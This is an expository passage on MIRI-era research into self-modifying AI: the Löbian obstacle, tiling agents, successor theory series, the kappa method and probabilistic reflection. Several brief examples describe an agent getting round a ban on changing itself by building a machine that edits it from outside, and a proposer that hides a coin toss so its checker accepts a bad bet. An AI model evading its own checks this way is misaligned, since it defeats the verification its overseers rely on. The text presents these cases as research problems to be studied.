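In 2007 Yudkowsky defended formal proof on the grounds that small risks add up over many rewrites. Fallenstein put figures on this argument in a 2013 MIRI interview with Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. An AI might rewrite itself billions of times. If the risks are independent, the risk at each rewrite must average no more than about one in 100 billion for the AI's goal to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

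Testing could hardly show that the risk was this low. Even 300 billion trial rewrites without a failure would give only about 95 per cent confidence that it was below one in 100 billion. The trials would also have to resemble the real case, and Fallenstein pointed out that the important question is what an early rewrite will lead to once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that beforehand. Yudkowsky likewise thought statistical tests were unsuitable for any change that could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to the code that represents the AI's goal.

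With proofs, the risk does not grow with each rewrite in this way, because they are all as reliable as the axioms they start from. If the axioms are false, many of the proofs may fail together. Cosmic rays can still flip a bit in a real computer. Fallenstein's answer was to prove that the program would behave correctly on an ideal computer, then use error correction and probabilistic reasoning to deal with the physical one.

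A proof also covers only what its authors thought to specify. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives the example of an encryption system from 1979. Its inventor, Michael Rabin, proved that an efficient method of breaking it would also be an efficient method of factoring large numbers, which nobody had found. Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which Rabin's proof had not allowed for. MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and recommended proof only as a way to gain more confidence than other methods could give.

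Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford student who had attended the April workshop, doubted that proof was the only way to prevent risks from accumulating. He would have started with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present one. Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and is lost if that share ever reaches zero. If it starts with 90 per cent and follows a strategy under which its expected share never falls, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever, even though every step is risky. Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal without explaining how to achieve it. Steinhardt replied that the restatement was useful because it suggested a rule for acting, such as taking a risk only when the agent expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. Another commenter observed that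 the risks could shrink over time. Risks of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on add up to less than 2 per cent. Each rewrite therefore need not meet the same extreme standard, but most rewrites in a long series still have to be very safe, and neither reply includes a method of making them so.

Muehlhauser also asked about people who feel they could change themselves many times without losing their goals. Fallenstein thought such people underestimated the problem, since no human has yet redesigned their own brain. Muehlhauser agreed, and mentioned that he had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism even though, as far as anyone knew, his brain's basic learning algorithms had not changed significantly.

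They were less sure how much of an AI needed proofs. Muehlhauser pointed out that engineers verify only small parts of a flight control system because the work is so laborious. Fallenstein expected a future AI to prove theorems about all its own components, though some theorems might be modest, such as a guarantee that an image-processing routine finishes on time. Fallenstein did not expect the AI to use logic to reason about objects such as chairs.

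### A parent and its successor

The simplest version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has two agents: a parent, A1, and a successor it may build, A0. A0 has a goal, G, and takes an action only if it can prove in some theory T that the action will achieve G. T might be Peano arithmetic (PA) or something stronger.

A1 also acts only on proofs, and building A0 is one of its possible actions. A1 can't expect to prove that A0 will achieve G, because A0 may find no suitable action. It therefore tries to prove that building A0 will lead either to G or to a harmless null outcome in which A0 does nothing.

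As an illustration, imagine two registers, each of which stores a number. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent earns $20. If nobody touches the registers, it earns nothing. Any other result costs it $1,000. The solution is 2 and 6, but suppose that A1 has not worked this out and wants to leave the problem to A0. It might reason as follows:

1. A0's code allows it to enter a pair of numbers only if it has a proof in T that the pair wins.
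2. So if A0 enters a pair, T proves that the pair wins.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So if A0 enters a pair, the pair wins.
5. If A0 enters nothing, the registers stay as they are and nobody loses any money.
6. So building A0 will either earn $20 or do no harm.

A1 can establish steps 1, 2 and 5 by examining A0's code and the registers. Step 3 is different because it is a claim about mathematics. In symbols, with □ for "T proves", it consists of the claim

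□P → P

for every statement P. Logicians call this set of claims the *soundness schema* for T.

The argument fails at step 3 if A1 also uses T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P, and A1 needs this implication for every pair that A0 might enter, including losing ones. For example, 3 and 5 add up to 8 but multiply to 15. A1 can easily prove that this pair loses, but it must also rule out A0 entering it, which requires showing that T cannot prove that 3 × 5 = 12. T can prove that only if T is inconsistent, so A1 would have to prove in T that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids this unless T is inconsistent. A1 therefore cannot complete the argument and does not build A0.

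The result is strange because A1's designers would accept the argument. They chose T because they believe what it proves, and they would build A0 for the reasons in the list. A1 could also check and accept any single proof that A0 showed it, such as a proof that 2 and 6 win. But it cannot approve all of A0's future proofs before seeing them. The mathematician Nik Weaver drew this distinction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He noted that an agent needs much more to delegate its actions in general than to endorse another agent's judgement about one action.

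An obvious remedy, adding the soundness schema for T to T itself, fails because a theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. A logician can write down such a theory, but since it proves □P → P for every P, it also proves every P by Löb's theorem. An agent that used it could prove that 3 and 5 win, that 1 and 1 win, and that any action achieves any goal.

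### Why the line of successors ends

A1 can approve A0 if A1 uses a stronger theory than A0 does. Let T0 be the set theory ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. If A1 uses T1 and A0 uses T0, step 3 is one of A1's axioms, so the argument works.

However, A0 then uses a weaker mathematical theory than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T7. It can build a successor that uses T6, which can build one that uses T5, and so on until the agent uses T0 after seven rewrites. T0 has no axiom that would justify an eighth rewrite by the same argument, even one that only makes a subroutine slightly faster.

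A designer could start with T1,000,000,000 instead, and the limit might then never matter in practice. Fallenstein and Soares still found this sort of solution unsatisfactory. The number of rewrites the agent can make depends on an arbitrary choice at the start, and the agent has to give up some of its mathematics with every change, however small.

An agent also runs out of rewrites if it starts with a theory that contains the soundness schema for every theory on the list. Its successor must use some particular theory on the list, such as T1,000,000, and has only a million rewrites left. Logicians can extend the list by numbering theories with ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

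A successor that uses a weaker theory loses real mathematics, though much of it is remote from engineering. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they choose. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all hydras at once. Adding the soundness schema for PA makes the general proof possible, because the stronger theory proves that PA has a proof for every height, and the schema implies that all those proofs are correct. If an agent using this stronger theory built a successor that used PA, the successor could not prove the general result.

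### Three demands on a self-modifying agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described three principles that a self-modifying agent should satisfy. An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving up any one of them, but each option has a drawback.

The *Vingean principle* is that an agent should not have to predict exactly what a smarter successor will do. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who wrote about how hard it is to imagine minds greater than one's own. Without this principle, A1 could run A0's search in advance, see that A0 will enter 2 and 6, and check that this pair wins. A1 would then need no general belief about T, but it would already have solved the problem, and A0 would only be entering the numbers. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make in a match, since otherwise they could have beaten the world champion themselves. They were confident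 in it because they knew how it chose its moves. A1's argument in the list likewise refers to whatever pair A0 enters, never to a specific pair.

According to the *tiling principle*, an agent should be able to approve a successor that is very similar to itself. Without this requirement, an agent can pass weaker and weaker theories to its successors until it runs out of them. It may also be able to justify a complete redesign that uses weak enough mathematics, but not a change to one line of its own code. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone is an action like any other, so the agent must also justify continuing to run as it is, and the obstacle applies to that as well.

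The *naturalistic principle* is that an agent should treat itself as part of the world and judge changes to itself as it judges its other actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of such problems, describes the agent's future self as just another part of its environment. Many formal models do not satisfy the principle. AIXI, for example, assumes that its future self will go on maximising expected utility, whereas an agent that follows the principle has to establish this.

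If an agent does not have to follow the naturalistic principle, its designer can write separate rules for external and internal actions. An external action must achieve the goal. An internal change only has to produce a version of the agent that proves each action satisfies these same rules before taking it. When A1 considers an internal change, it can stop at something like step 2 in the list. It has to prove that its successor will have proofs, but it never has to conclude that they are correct.

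The drawback is that somebody must draw a boundary between the agent and the world. If the agent plugs in a new processor, it is unclear whether the processor is inside or outside. The agent might also get around a ban on some internal change by building a machine that opens its case and makes the change from outside, much as Omohundro had predicted in 2008. If the agent applied the lenient rule to everything, so that an action was allowed if it either achieved the goal or was provably allowed, the rule would permit anything. T could prove from the rule that every provably allowed action is allowed. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is allowed, including entering 3 and 5.

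### Separating the proposer from the checker

A1 has to understand A0 well enough to prove things about it, which seems to require that A0 be simple. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed dividing an agent into two parts, a suggester and a small verifier. The suggester looks for good actions by any method and gives each one to the verifier, along with a proof that the action achieves the goal. The agent acts only if the verifier finds no mistake in the proof.

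In the register problem, the proposer might guess at random, solve a quadratic equation, or use a neural network that nobody understands. It can easily supply a proof if it suggests 2 and 6, but it cannot supply one for 3 and 5, so the checker rejects that pair. A parent considering such a successor can therefore examine only the checker, and an agent can replace its own proposer with a cleverer one without proving anything about how the new one works. The design resembles Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which also rewrites itself only after finding a proof.

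Fallenstein and Soares wrote out a version of this design using expected utility. If the proposer fails, their agent takes a fallback action, which could be as simple as doing nothing. The proposer must prove that its suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Goertzel had wanted an AI to be probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive, and Fallenstein and Soares connected the design with his phrase. A good proposer would provide the first quality, and the checker and a harmless fallback would provide the second.

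This version also shows exactly where the obstacle enters. Suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a new version of the same design. It must prove that the new version will do at least as well as the old fallback. It can try to do this in two steps:

EU(new version) ≥ EU(new fallback) ≥ EU(old fallback)

The inequality on the right compares two known courses of action, and the agent may well be able to prove it. The one on the left depends on the new checker. The new version departs from its fallback only when the checker has accepted a proof that something else is at least as good, so the inequality holds if everything the checker accepts is true. This condition is the soundness schema again, which the agent cannot prove if both versions use ZFC. It therefore rejects a replacement that its designers would consider obviously safe. Dividing the agent in two reduces how much code the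 parent has to examine, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

The division also depends on a property of logic called monotonicity, meaning that a valid proof stays valid when someone learns more facts. A lazy or hostile proposer can withhold a good idea, but it cannot make a true conclusion false by hiding information. Probabilities do not have this property. Suppose a checker accepts any bet with an expected payoff of at least $20, and the proposer offers one on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The expected payoff is $30, so the checker accepts. If the proposer has already seen the coin land tails and does not mention it, the agent has accepted a bet worth $10. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* lists as an open problem the search for a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that use probabilities.

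### Whether the obstacle is peculiar to proofs

Since a real AI would be uncertain about nearly everything, it mattered whether the obstacle would disappear once agents stopped relying on proofs. Fallenstein doubted that it would. Löb's theorem is one of several results about the limits of self-reference, including Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, and Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently powerful formal language cannot define its own truth. Fallenstein noted that similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. However, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents could tile.

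The obstacle extends beyond arithmetic to the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe belief. These logics usually assume that an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, and that when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem once the agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent, including ones that underlie most models of agents in game theory. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction.

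## Attempts to get round the Löbian obstacle

An agent that moves to a weaker theory with each successor eventually reaches the weakest theory on its list. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a list with no last member. Its theories, W0, W1, W2 and so on, each consist of Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the soundness schema for the next one. W0 therefore has the axiom "if W1 proves P, then P" for every statement P, and W1 has the same axioms about W2. An agent using W0 could approve a successor using W1, which could approve one using W2. The theories' definitions differ only in their numbers, so none of them looks weaker than the one before.

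Since each definition refers to the next, it was not obvious that they described anything at all. Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved at the December 2013 workshop that exactly one series fits them, as Stiennon (2013) reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. Unfortunately, every theory in it is inconsistent:

1. Suppose PA proves that every theory in the series is inconsistent.
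2. Each theory includes PA, so each proves that the next one is inconsistent.
3. Each theory also proves that the next one is consistent, because this follows from the soundness schema.
4. So every theory in the series is inconsistent.
5. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if it proves the series inconsistent, then the series is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the series is inconsistent.
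6. W0 therefore proves both that W1 is inconsistent and that W1 is consistent.

An agent using W0 could prove that any action achieves any goal.

### Herreshoff's condition

The argument depends on PA being able to prove step 3 for the whole series at once. Herreshoff prevented this by adding a condition to the axioms. Logicians can encode any proof as a number, and in the repaired series the axioms of the theory numbered *n* have this form:

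If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then if the next theory proves P, P is true.

PA can check the condition for any particular number by decoding it and seeing whether it is a valid proof of 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, every number passes, so each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. But PA cannot prove that every number passes, because it is too weak to prove that set theory is consistent.

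Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also showed that no other argument would produce a contradiction. If W0 did prove one, the proof would contain a first false line. PA's axioms are true and valid steps preserve truth, so that line would have to be one of the new axioms. Such an axiom can be false only if its number passes the check and W1 proves something false. The same reasoning applies to W1's proof, then to W2's, and so on, so every number would pass the check, which would mean that set theory is consistent. A contradiction in W0 would therefore allow a theory only slightly stronger than PA to prove that set theory is consistent, which is impossible unless set theory is inconsistent.

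The repair gives the agent a false belief. A similar use of Löb's theorem shows that every theory in the repaired series proves that set theory is *inconsistent*, so the agent is sure that some number will fail the check, although none ever does. This could affect its actions. Suppose it wants a button pressed, and it can build a machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory and presses the button on finding one. The agent would prove that this plan works, but the machine would search forever.

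Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoided the false belief by weakening the axioms. Fallenstein developed this version with Christiano. Its axioms are true, and in each theory they state only that the next theory is consistent, under the same condition about *n*.

For some goals, a successor's proofs can be trusted as long as its theory is consistent. Suppose the goal is never to destroy the world, and a computer could in principle simulate the world. If an action were going to destroy the world at some time, PA could prove this by working through the history up to that time. A successor's theory that included PA and also proved the action safe would then be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, its proofs of safety are correct. The argument does not cover a goal such as eventually curing a disease, because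 working through a finite stretch of history cannot prove that the cure will never come.

Each of Fallenstein's theories proves that the next is consistent, which the next cannot prove about itself, so something is lost at each step. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so by that measure the theories stop getting weaker after finitely many steps.

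*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses a theorem that suggests Herreshoff could not have avoided his false belief by choosing a better condition. 2-consistency is a stronger form of consistency that also rules out certain false theorems. The theorem shows that no computer program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A theory that proves the soundness schema for the next one also proves that the next one is 2-consistent, so any computable series of the kind Herreshoff wanted must contain theories that prove falsehoods.

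### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein had posted another way round the obstacle in August 2012, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. It is based on a game run by Professor Quirrell, a character from Harry Potter. The player starts with one point. In each round Quirrell shows the player a program, and the player can stop and keep the points, double them, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, that program chooses in the next round, when Quirrell shows it another program. Because Quirrell tries to make the player self-destruct, the player should double only if the program shown will not self-destruct and will double only on programs that are safe in the same way.

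A program that doubles whenever it can prove the next program safe will reject a copy of itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein's program looks for a proof that the next program is safe for κ steps, which means that nothing will self-destruct in the next κ rounds. The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for a whole number, but the program's theory does not specify which. In the version that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published in 2013, the theory's special axioms have this form:

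If κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

With these axioms, the program can approve a copy of itself:

1. The copy doubles only if the theory proves that the next program is safe for κ steps.
2. So if κ is greater than 0, any program on which the copy doubles is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The copy's own move takes one step and is never self-destruction, so the copy is safe for κ steps.
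4. If κ is 0, there are no rounds to survive, so the copy is again safe for κ steps.

Nothing here depends on how long the copy searches for proofs, so the program can also approve a successor that searches for longer.

The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, so everything the theory proves is true of 0. If κ is 1, they amount to the statement that everything the theory proves is true of 0, which the previous step established. The same argument works for every later number. Someone outside the system can conclude that a program which the theory proves safe for κ steps is safe forever. The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself, because it would have to trust its own theory in general, which Löb's theorem rules out.

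It is hard to say what such an agent believes. Planning for exactly κ rounds would make sense if κ were the number of rounds left in the game, but κ does not measure anything in the world. The agent behaves as if a countdown of unknown length were running and nothing mattered after it ended. Its successor has one fewer step to plan for, yet uses the same symbol κ and the same axioms. Fallenstein wondered in 2012 whether the method was "just a hack", and was unsure whether it would still work for agents that maximise expected utility. After a reader found a problem in the original proof, Fallenstein posted a second attempt on 22 August.

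In the comments, Dai solved the game with a program that recognises versions of itself. Yudkowsky replied that he and Herreshoff had tried such methods, and that the methods all treated replacing oneself differently from acting on the world. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors would not benefit from its special rule for self-modification.

Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's methods do not have this fault. They treat building a successor like any other action, allow the successor to have nearly the same design, and do not require the parent to predict its moves. They differ in other ways:

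| | Successors without end? | Proves only truths? | Same theory for parent and successor? | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's series | Yes | No | No | Any |
| Fallenstein's series | Yes | Yes | No | Those whose failure would show up in finite time |
| κ method | Yes | Yes, for every value of κ | Yes | Safety for κ steps |

### Acting without concluding

The mathematician Nik Weaver, who took part in the December workshop, thought that any solution to the problem of delegating actions would probably be unnatural in some way. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, he began with an easier problem, in which a machine may act only when it has proved a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof. The machine knows that the assistant is reliable,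 but it cannot infer that the statement is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

A designer could let the machine act whenever it has proved that the statement is provable. This solves the assistant problem but not a related one, in which the machine must prove that something is true of every number. It may prove that every case has a proof but be unable to prove the general statement. Weaver showed that this happens in every consistent theory with computable axioms that includes PA. Each such theory proves that, for every number, it can prove that the number does not encode a contradiction in the theory. If it could also prove that no number encodes one, it would prove its own consistency.

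Weaver's solution uses the concept of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that has a perfect justification. His axioms allow an agent to infer from a statement that it is assertible, but not the reverse. They also use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Under these restrictions, a theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible without contradicting itself. The designer then adds a rule that if a statement permits some action, the claim that the statement is assertible permits that action too. The machine can now act on its assistant's report without concluding that the statement is true. Weaver proved that this will not lead the machine to act on a false statement of arithmetic if the arithmetic it started with is sound.

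This is enough for an assistant that only proves theorems. For successors that act by themselves, Weaver used an endless decreasing sequence of numbers, κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on. An agent with number κ acts if it can prove that its action makes it assertible that the goal will be achieved, or assertible that this is assertible, and so on through κ levels. The parent's number is one higher than its successor's, which gives it the extra level it needs to approve the successor. A countdown from any ordinary whole number must end, so κ1 has to be larger than all of them. Weaver suggested thinking of it as an unspecified, very large number.

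*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes a similar approach, in which a program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future rather than proving its own safety directly. The post warns that the method is likely to be brittle.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* avoids Löb's theorem with two logics in which an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. Whatever the agent knows is still true, and its beliefs are still consistent. In the stronger logic, the agent can believe a statement only if its other beliefs don't rule out that it knows the statement.

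Choosing different axioms about belief may suit a model of human belief, but it is less useful for a program that acts on proofs. A theory such as PA can always check its own proofs, whatever axioms about belief the designer chooses. Avoiding the contradiction also does not show that a parent would approve its successor.

### Sensors and probabilities

The agents in these models know everything relevant when they act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted successors that could learn from sensors, so the parent must approve decisions based on information it does not have. The parent could check the successor's response to every possible reading, but ten on-off sensors have 1,024 combinations, and each additional sensor doubles that number.

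The parent could instead prove the general claim that whatever the successor concludes from true readings is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff needed set theory to express this claim. The parent's own parent needed set theory plus an assumption that set theory has a model, and each earlier generation needed a stronger theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought the κ method might remove this new need for ever stronger theories, but they had not written out a proof.

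Probability caused more trouble because an estimate, unlike a proof, can mislead when a fact is missing. In the coin example of the previous section, the proposer hid one bad toss from the checker. An adviser who sees every toss could suggest the bet only when the coin has landed tails. The checker would calculate an average payoff of $30 each time and accept, and the agent would always get $10.

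Yudkowsky and Herreshoff got round this by making the successor observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. The parent can then approve it, but the successor no longer chooses under uncertainty. It cannot even start with a probability, because if it sets some quantity at 0.7 and later observes that the quantity is 1, its theory contains the contradiction 0.7 = 1.

In the comments on Fallenstein's 2012 post, Dai questioned whether an AI that assigned probabilities to mathematical statements would face the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky could not see how calling a result uncertain would remove the problem. Fallenstein expected similar difficulties to return in another form, and had worked with proofs because it was at least clear how to think about them. Dai would have preferred to study uncertainty about mathematics, but he thought publishing the results might help people build dangerous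 AI as well as Friendly AI.

### Best, good enough, or better

An agent that uses probabilities also needs a rule for when an action is good enough to take. To prove that an action is the best, it would have to rule out every alternative, including every successor it could build. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought this possible only in trivial cases. One LessWrong reader objected that poker players maximise expected winnings without seeing all the cards, and that an agent with limited time could treat calculations it has not done like unseen cards. This is a reasonable ideal, but it requires a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which nobody had.

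The agent could instead accept any action whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^15 and the agent finds an action certain to yield 10^16. It could take that action with probability 0.3, do nothing with probability 0.6, and destroy 10^16 units of utility with probability 0.1. The expected utility is

0.3 × 10^16 − 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15

which exactly reaches the threshold. The rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the certain 10^16 to this lottery.

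Under a third rule, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called "meliorizing", the agent starts with a default plan and replaces it whenever it finds a better one. They imagined an agent that is built to save humanity from an asteroid and does nothing by default. The first alternative it considers would save 1,000 people and then shut the agent down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent accepts it and loses its chance to find a plan that would save billions.

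They meant the example as an objection to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Schmidhuber has a reply, because his machine compares each rewrite with the option of waiting for a better one, and a machine that valued this option correctly would keep looking. But it would have to estimate the results of a search before carrying it out, and the Gödel machine's definition does not include a way to make that estimate.

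Yudkowsky and Herreshoff still considered this rule more promising than a threshold. Fallenstein and Soares's design in the previous section is similar, because it accepts suggestions that are provably at least as good as its fallback. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ended their 2013 paper by admitting that nobody knew, even in outline, how an agent that reasons with probabilities and has limited computing power should pursue its goals.

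### Tiling results for updateless agents

In 2025, Demski and colleagues returned to maximising expected utility and presented what they called mathematical sketches of tiling theorems for Dai's updateless decision theory. Demski had come to prefer this approach because its solutions looked less suspicious than those designed to get round Löb's theorem.

The model includes actions that change how the agent will respond to later observations. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. An agent can therefore produce the same outward behaviour by modifying itself or by following a policy that already includes the new responses. The main assumption is that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour.

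The theorem for UDT1.1, which chooses a complete policy, follows immediately. Any self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that does not modify anything, so the agent never strictly prefers self-modification. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, leaving no later decision-maker to trust. Yudkowsky had raised the same objection when Dai suggested, in a comment on Fallenstein's post, that UDT1.1 already solved the problem. If a parent can work out its successor's whole strategy beforehand, the successor cannot be smarter than the parent.

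UDT1, Dai's earlier version, chooses its response to one input at a time and may not know how it will respond to other inputs. This is closer to a real case of trust, but Dai had found that UDT1 agents can fail to coordinate with themselves and get stuck on an inferior plan. An agent that expected this failure would want to rewrite itself.

If the agent never falls into such traps, it has no reason to modify itself, but assuming this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Demski and colleagues therefore proved another theorem from five narrower assumptions:

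- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot install further self-modifications.
- Changing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to change it when the agent would have given the new response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT1 elsewhere, though it need not know what UDT1 will choose.
- The agent expects the response that looks best by itself to be part of the best pair of responses.
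- The agent expects its later choice of the best response to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name now.

The proof compares forcing a particular response with letting the later self choose. Under the fairness assumption, forcing a response is worth no more than the best pair of responses the agent could choose. The other assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least that well if it lets its later self choose. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it reaches this conclusion without predicting what its later self will do.

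The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compared it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and conceded that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The limit on self-modification excludes most of the rewrites that worried the Singularity Institute, since a new learning algorithm would change many responses at once. The proof also requires probabilities that can refer to themselves. Christiano's approach to probabilistic reflection could supply these, but not in a form that a computer could run.

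An agent with limited computing power may also start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so acting on the policy that looked best at the start would be a poor idea. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it works out later unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Omega then tosses the coin, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails to agents who would have paid on heads.

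If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay as if the coin were fair. The same rule should apply to an agent's calculations, which requires treating their results as observations. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed doing this by counting each new state of the agent's beliefs as an observation. Demski and colleagues think the agent's beliefs must meet further conditions, which they have only sketched, and they have not yet proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

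## Probabilistic reflection

An agent that trusted its own mathematics would have to assert that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from asserting this, and Tarski's older theorem prevents it from even defining "true" in its own language. At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano proposed that the agent describe its own probabilities instead.

### Tarski's theorem

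Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no consistent theory as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA) can define truth for its own statements. A definition of truth would have to satisfy

True("A") ↔ A

for every statement A, where "A" in quotation marks is the number that encodes the statement. Gödel's method of building sentences that refer to themselves produces the liar sentence, L, which is equivalent to "L is not true". A contradiction follows:

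1. L holds if and only if L is not true, because that is what L says.
2. L is true if and only if L holds, by the definition of truth.
3. So L is true if and only if L is not true.

Tarski concluded that only a stronger language can define truth for a given language. For example, set theory can define truth for the statements of Peano arithmetic, but not for its own statements.

Other logicians gave the liar sentence a third value between true and false. *Infinitesimally False* explains why one extra value is not enough. If the liar sentence is "half-true", somebody can construct another sentence stating that it is itself neither true nor half-true. If this new sentence is true or half-true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true.

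### The reflection principle

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász released a draft of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" in March 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The four disliked using "undefined" as a third truth value because it applies to many useful statements about a system as well as to the paradoxes, and the system cannot express which statements are undefined. A probability carries more information than "undefined."

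Their system assigns a probability, P(A), to every statement A. The assignment is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

- Everything the underlying theory proves has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent statements have the same probability.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The draft's own list left out the second condition and required contradictions to have probability 0. John Baez, who discussed the paper on Google+ and then at greater length on his blog, thought this requirement was unnecessary. Readers of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the paper, could not even derive from the draft's list that "A and B" is as probable as "B and A", and proposed adding the second condition. With that condition added, the requirement about contradictions is unnecessary, as Baez thought. If C is a contradiction, then "C and C" and "C and not C" are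 both equivalent to C, so the third condition gives P(C) = P(C) + P(C), and P(C) must be 0.

Coherence does not stop a system from being wrong about itself. It could give some statement probability 1 and also be certain that it gives that statement less. The *reflection principle* rules this out. For every statement A and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(A) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(A) < *b*") = 1.

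In words, if the system gives a statement a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that it does so.

The implication cannot run in both directions in any coherent system. Let G be the sentence "the system assigns this sentence a probability below 1". Under a two-way principle, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the system assigned probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 1. That claim is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it was equal to 1.

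### "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%"

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) introduced the one-way principle with a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, W: "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%."

- Suppose the system gives W a probability of 20%. This lies between 10% and 30%, so the system is certain that its probability for W is in that range. It is then certain that W is true, and should have given it 100%.
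- Suppose it gives W 40%. It is then certain that its probability lies between 30% and 50%, and so that W is false, and should have given it 0%.
- Suppose it gives W exactly 30%. Any range that strictly contains 30% includes values on both sides, so the principle never makes the system certain that it is below 30% or certain that it is not.

The system therefore assigns W a probability of exactly 30%. It assigns probability 1 to the statements that this value is above 29.99% and that it is below 30.01%. It assigns 30% to the statement that the value is below 30%, because that statement is W itself. The system can place its probability for W within any margin, but cannot determine it exactly.

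Some LessWrong readers were disappointed that the implication ran only one way. Christiano pointed out that a partial converse follows from it. If the system gives any positive probability to the claim that P(A) lies between *a* and *b*, inclusive, then P(A) does lie there. He found the remaining imprecision easy to accept, since programmers already avoid testing whether two floating-point numbers are exactly equal.

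The imprecision makes the system assign probability 1 to some false sentences. A reader worked through the example of a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 1. If P(G) were below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) must be 1, which makes G false. The system nevertheless treats P(G) as less than 1, by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

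### Why such an assignment exists

W is one sentence, and the principle has to hold for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to each other. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines the proof that some assignment manages this:

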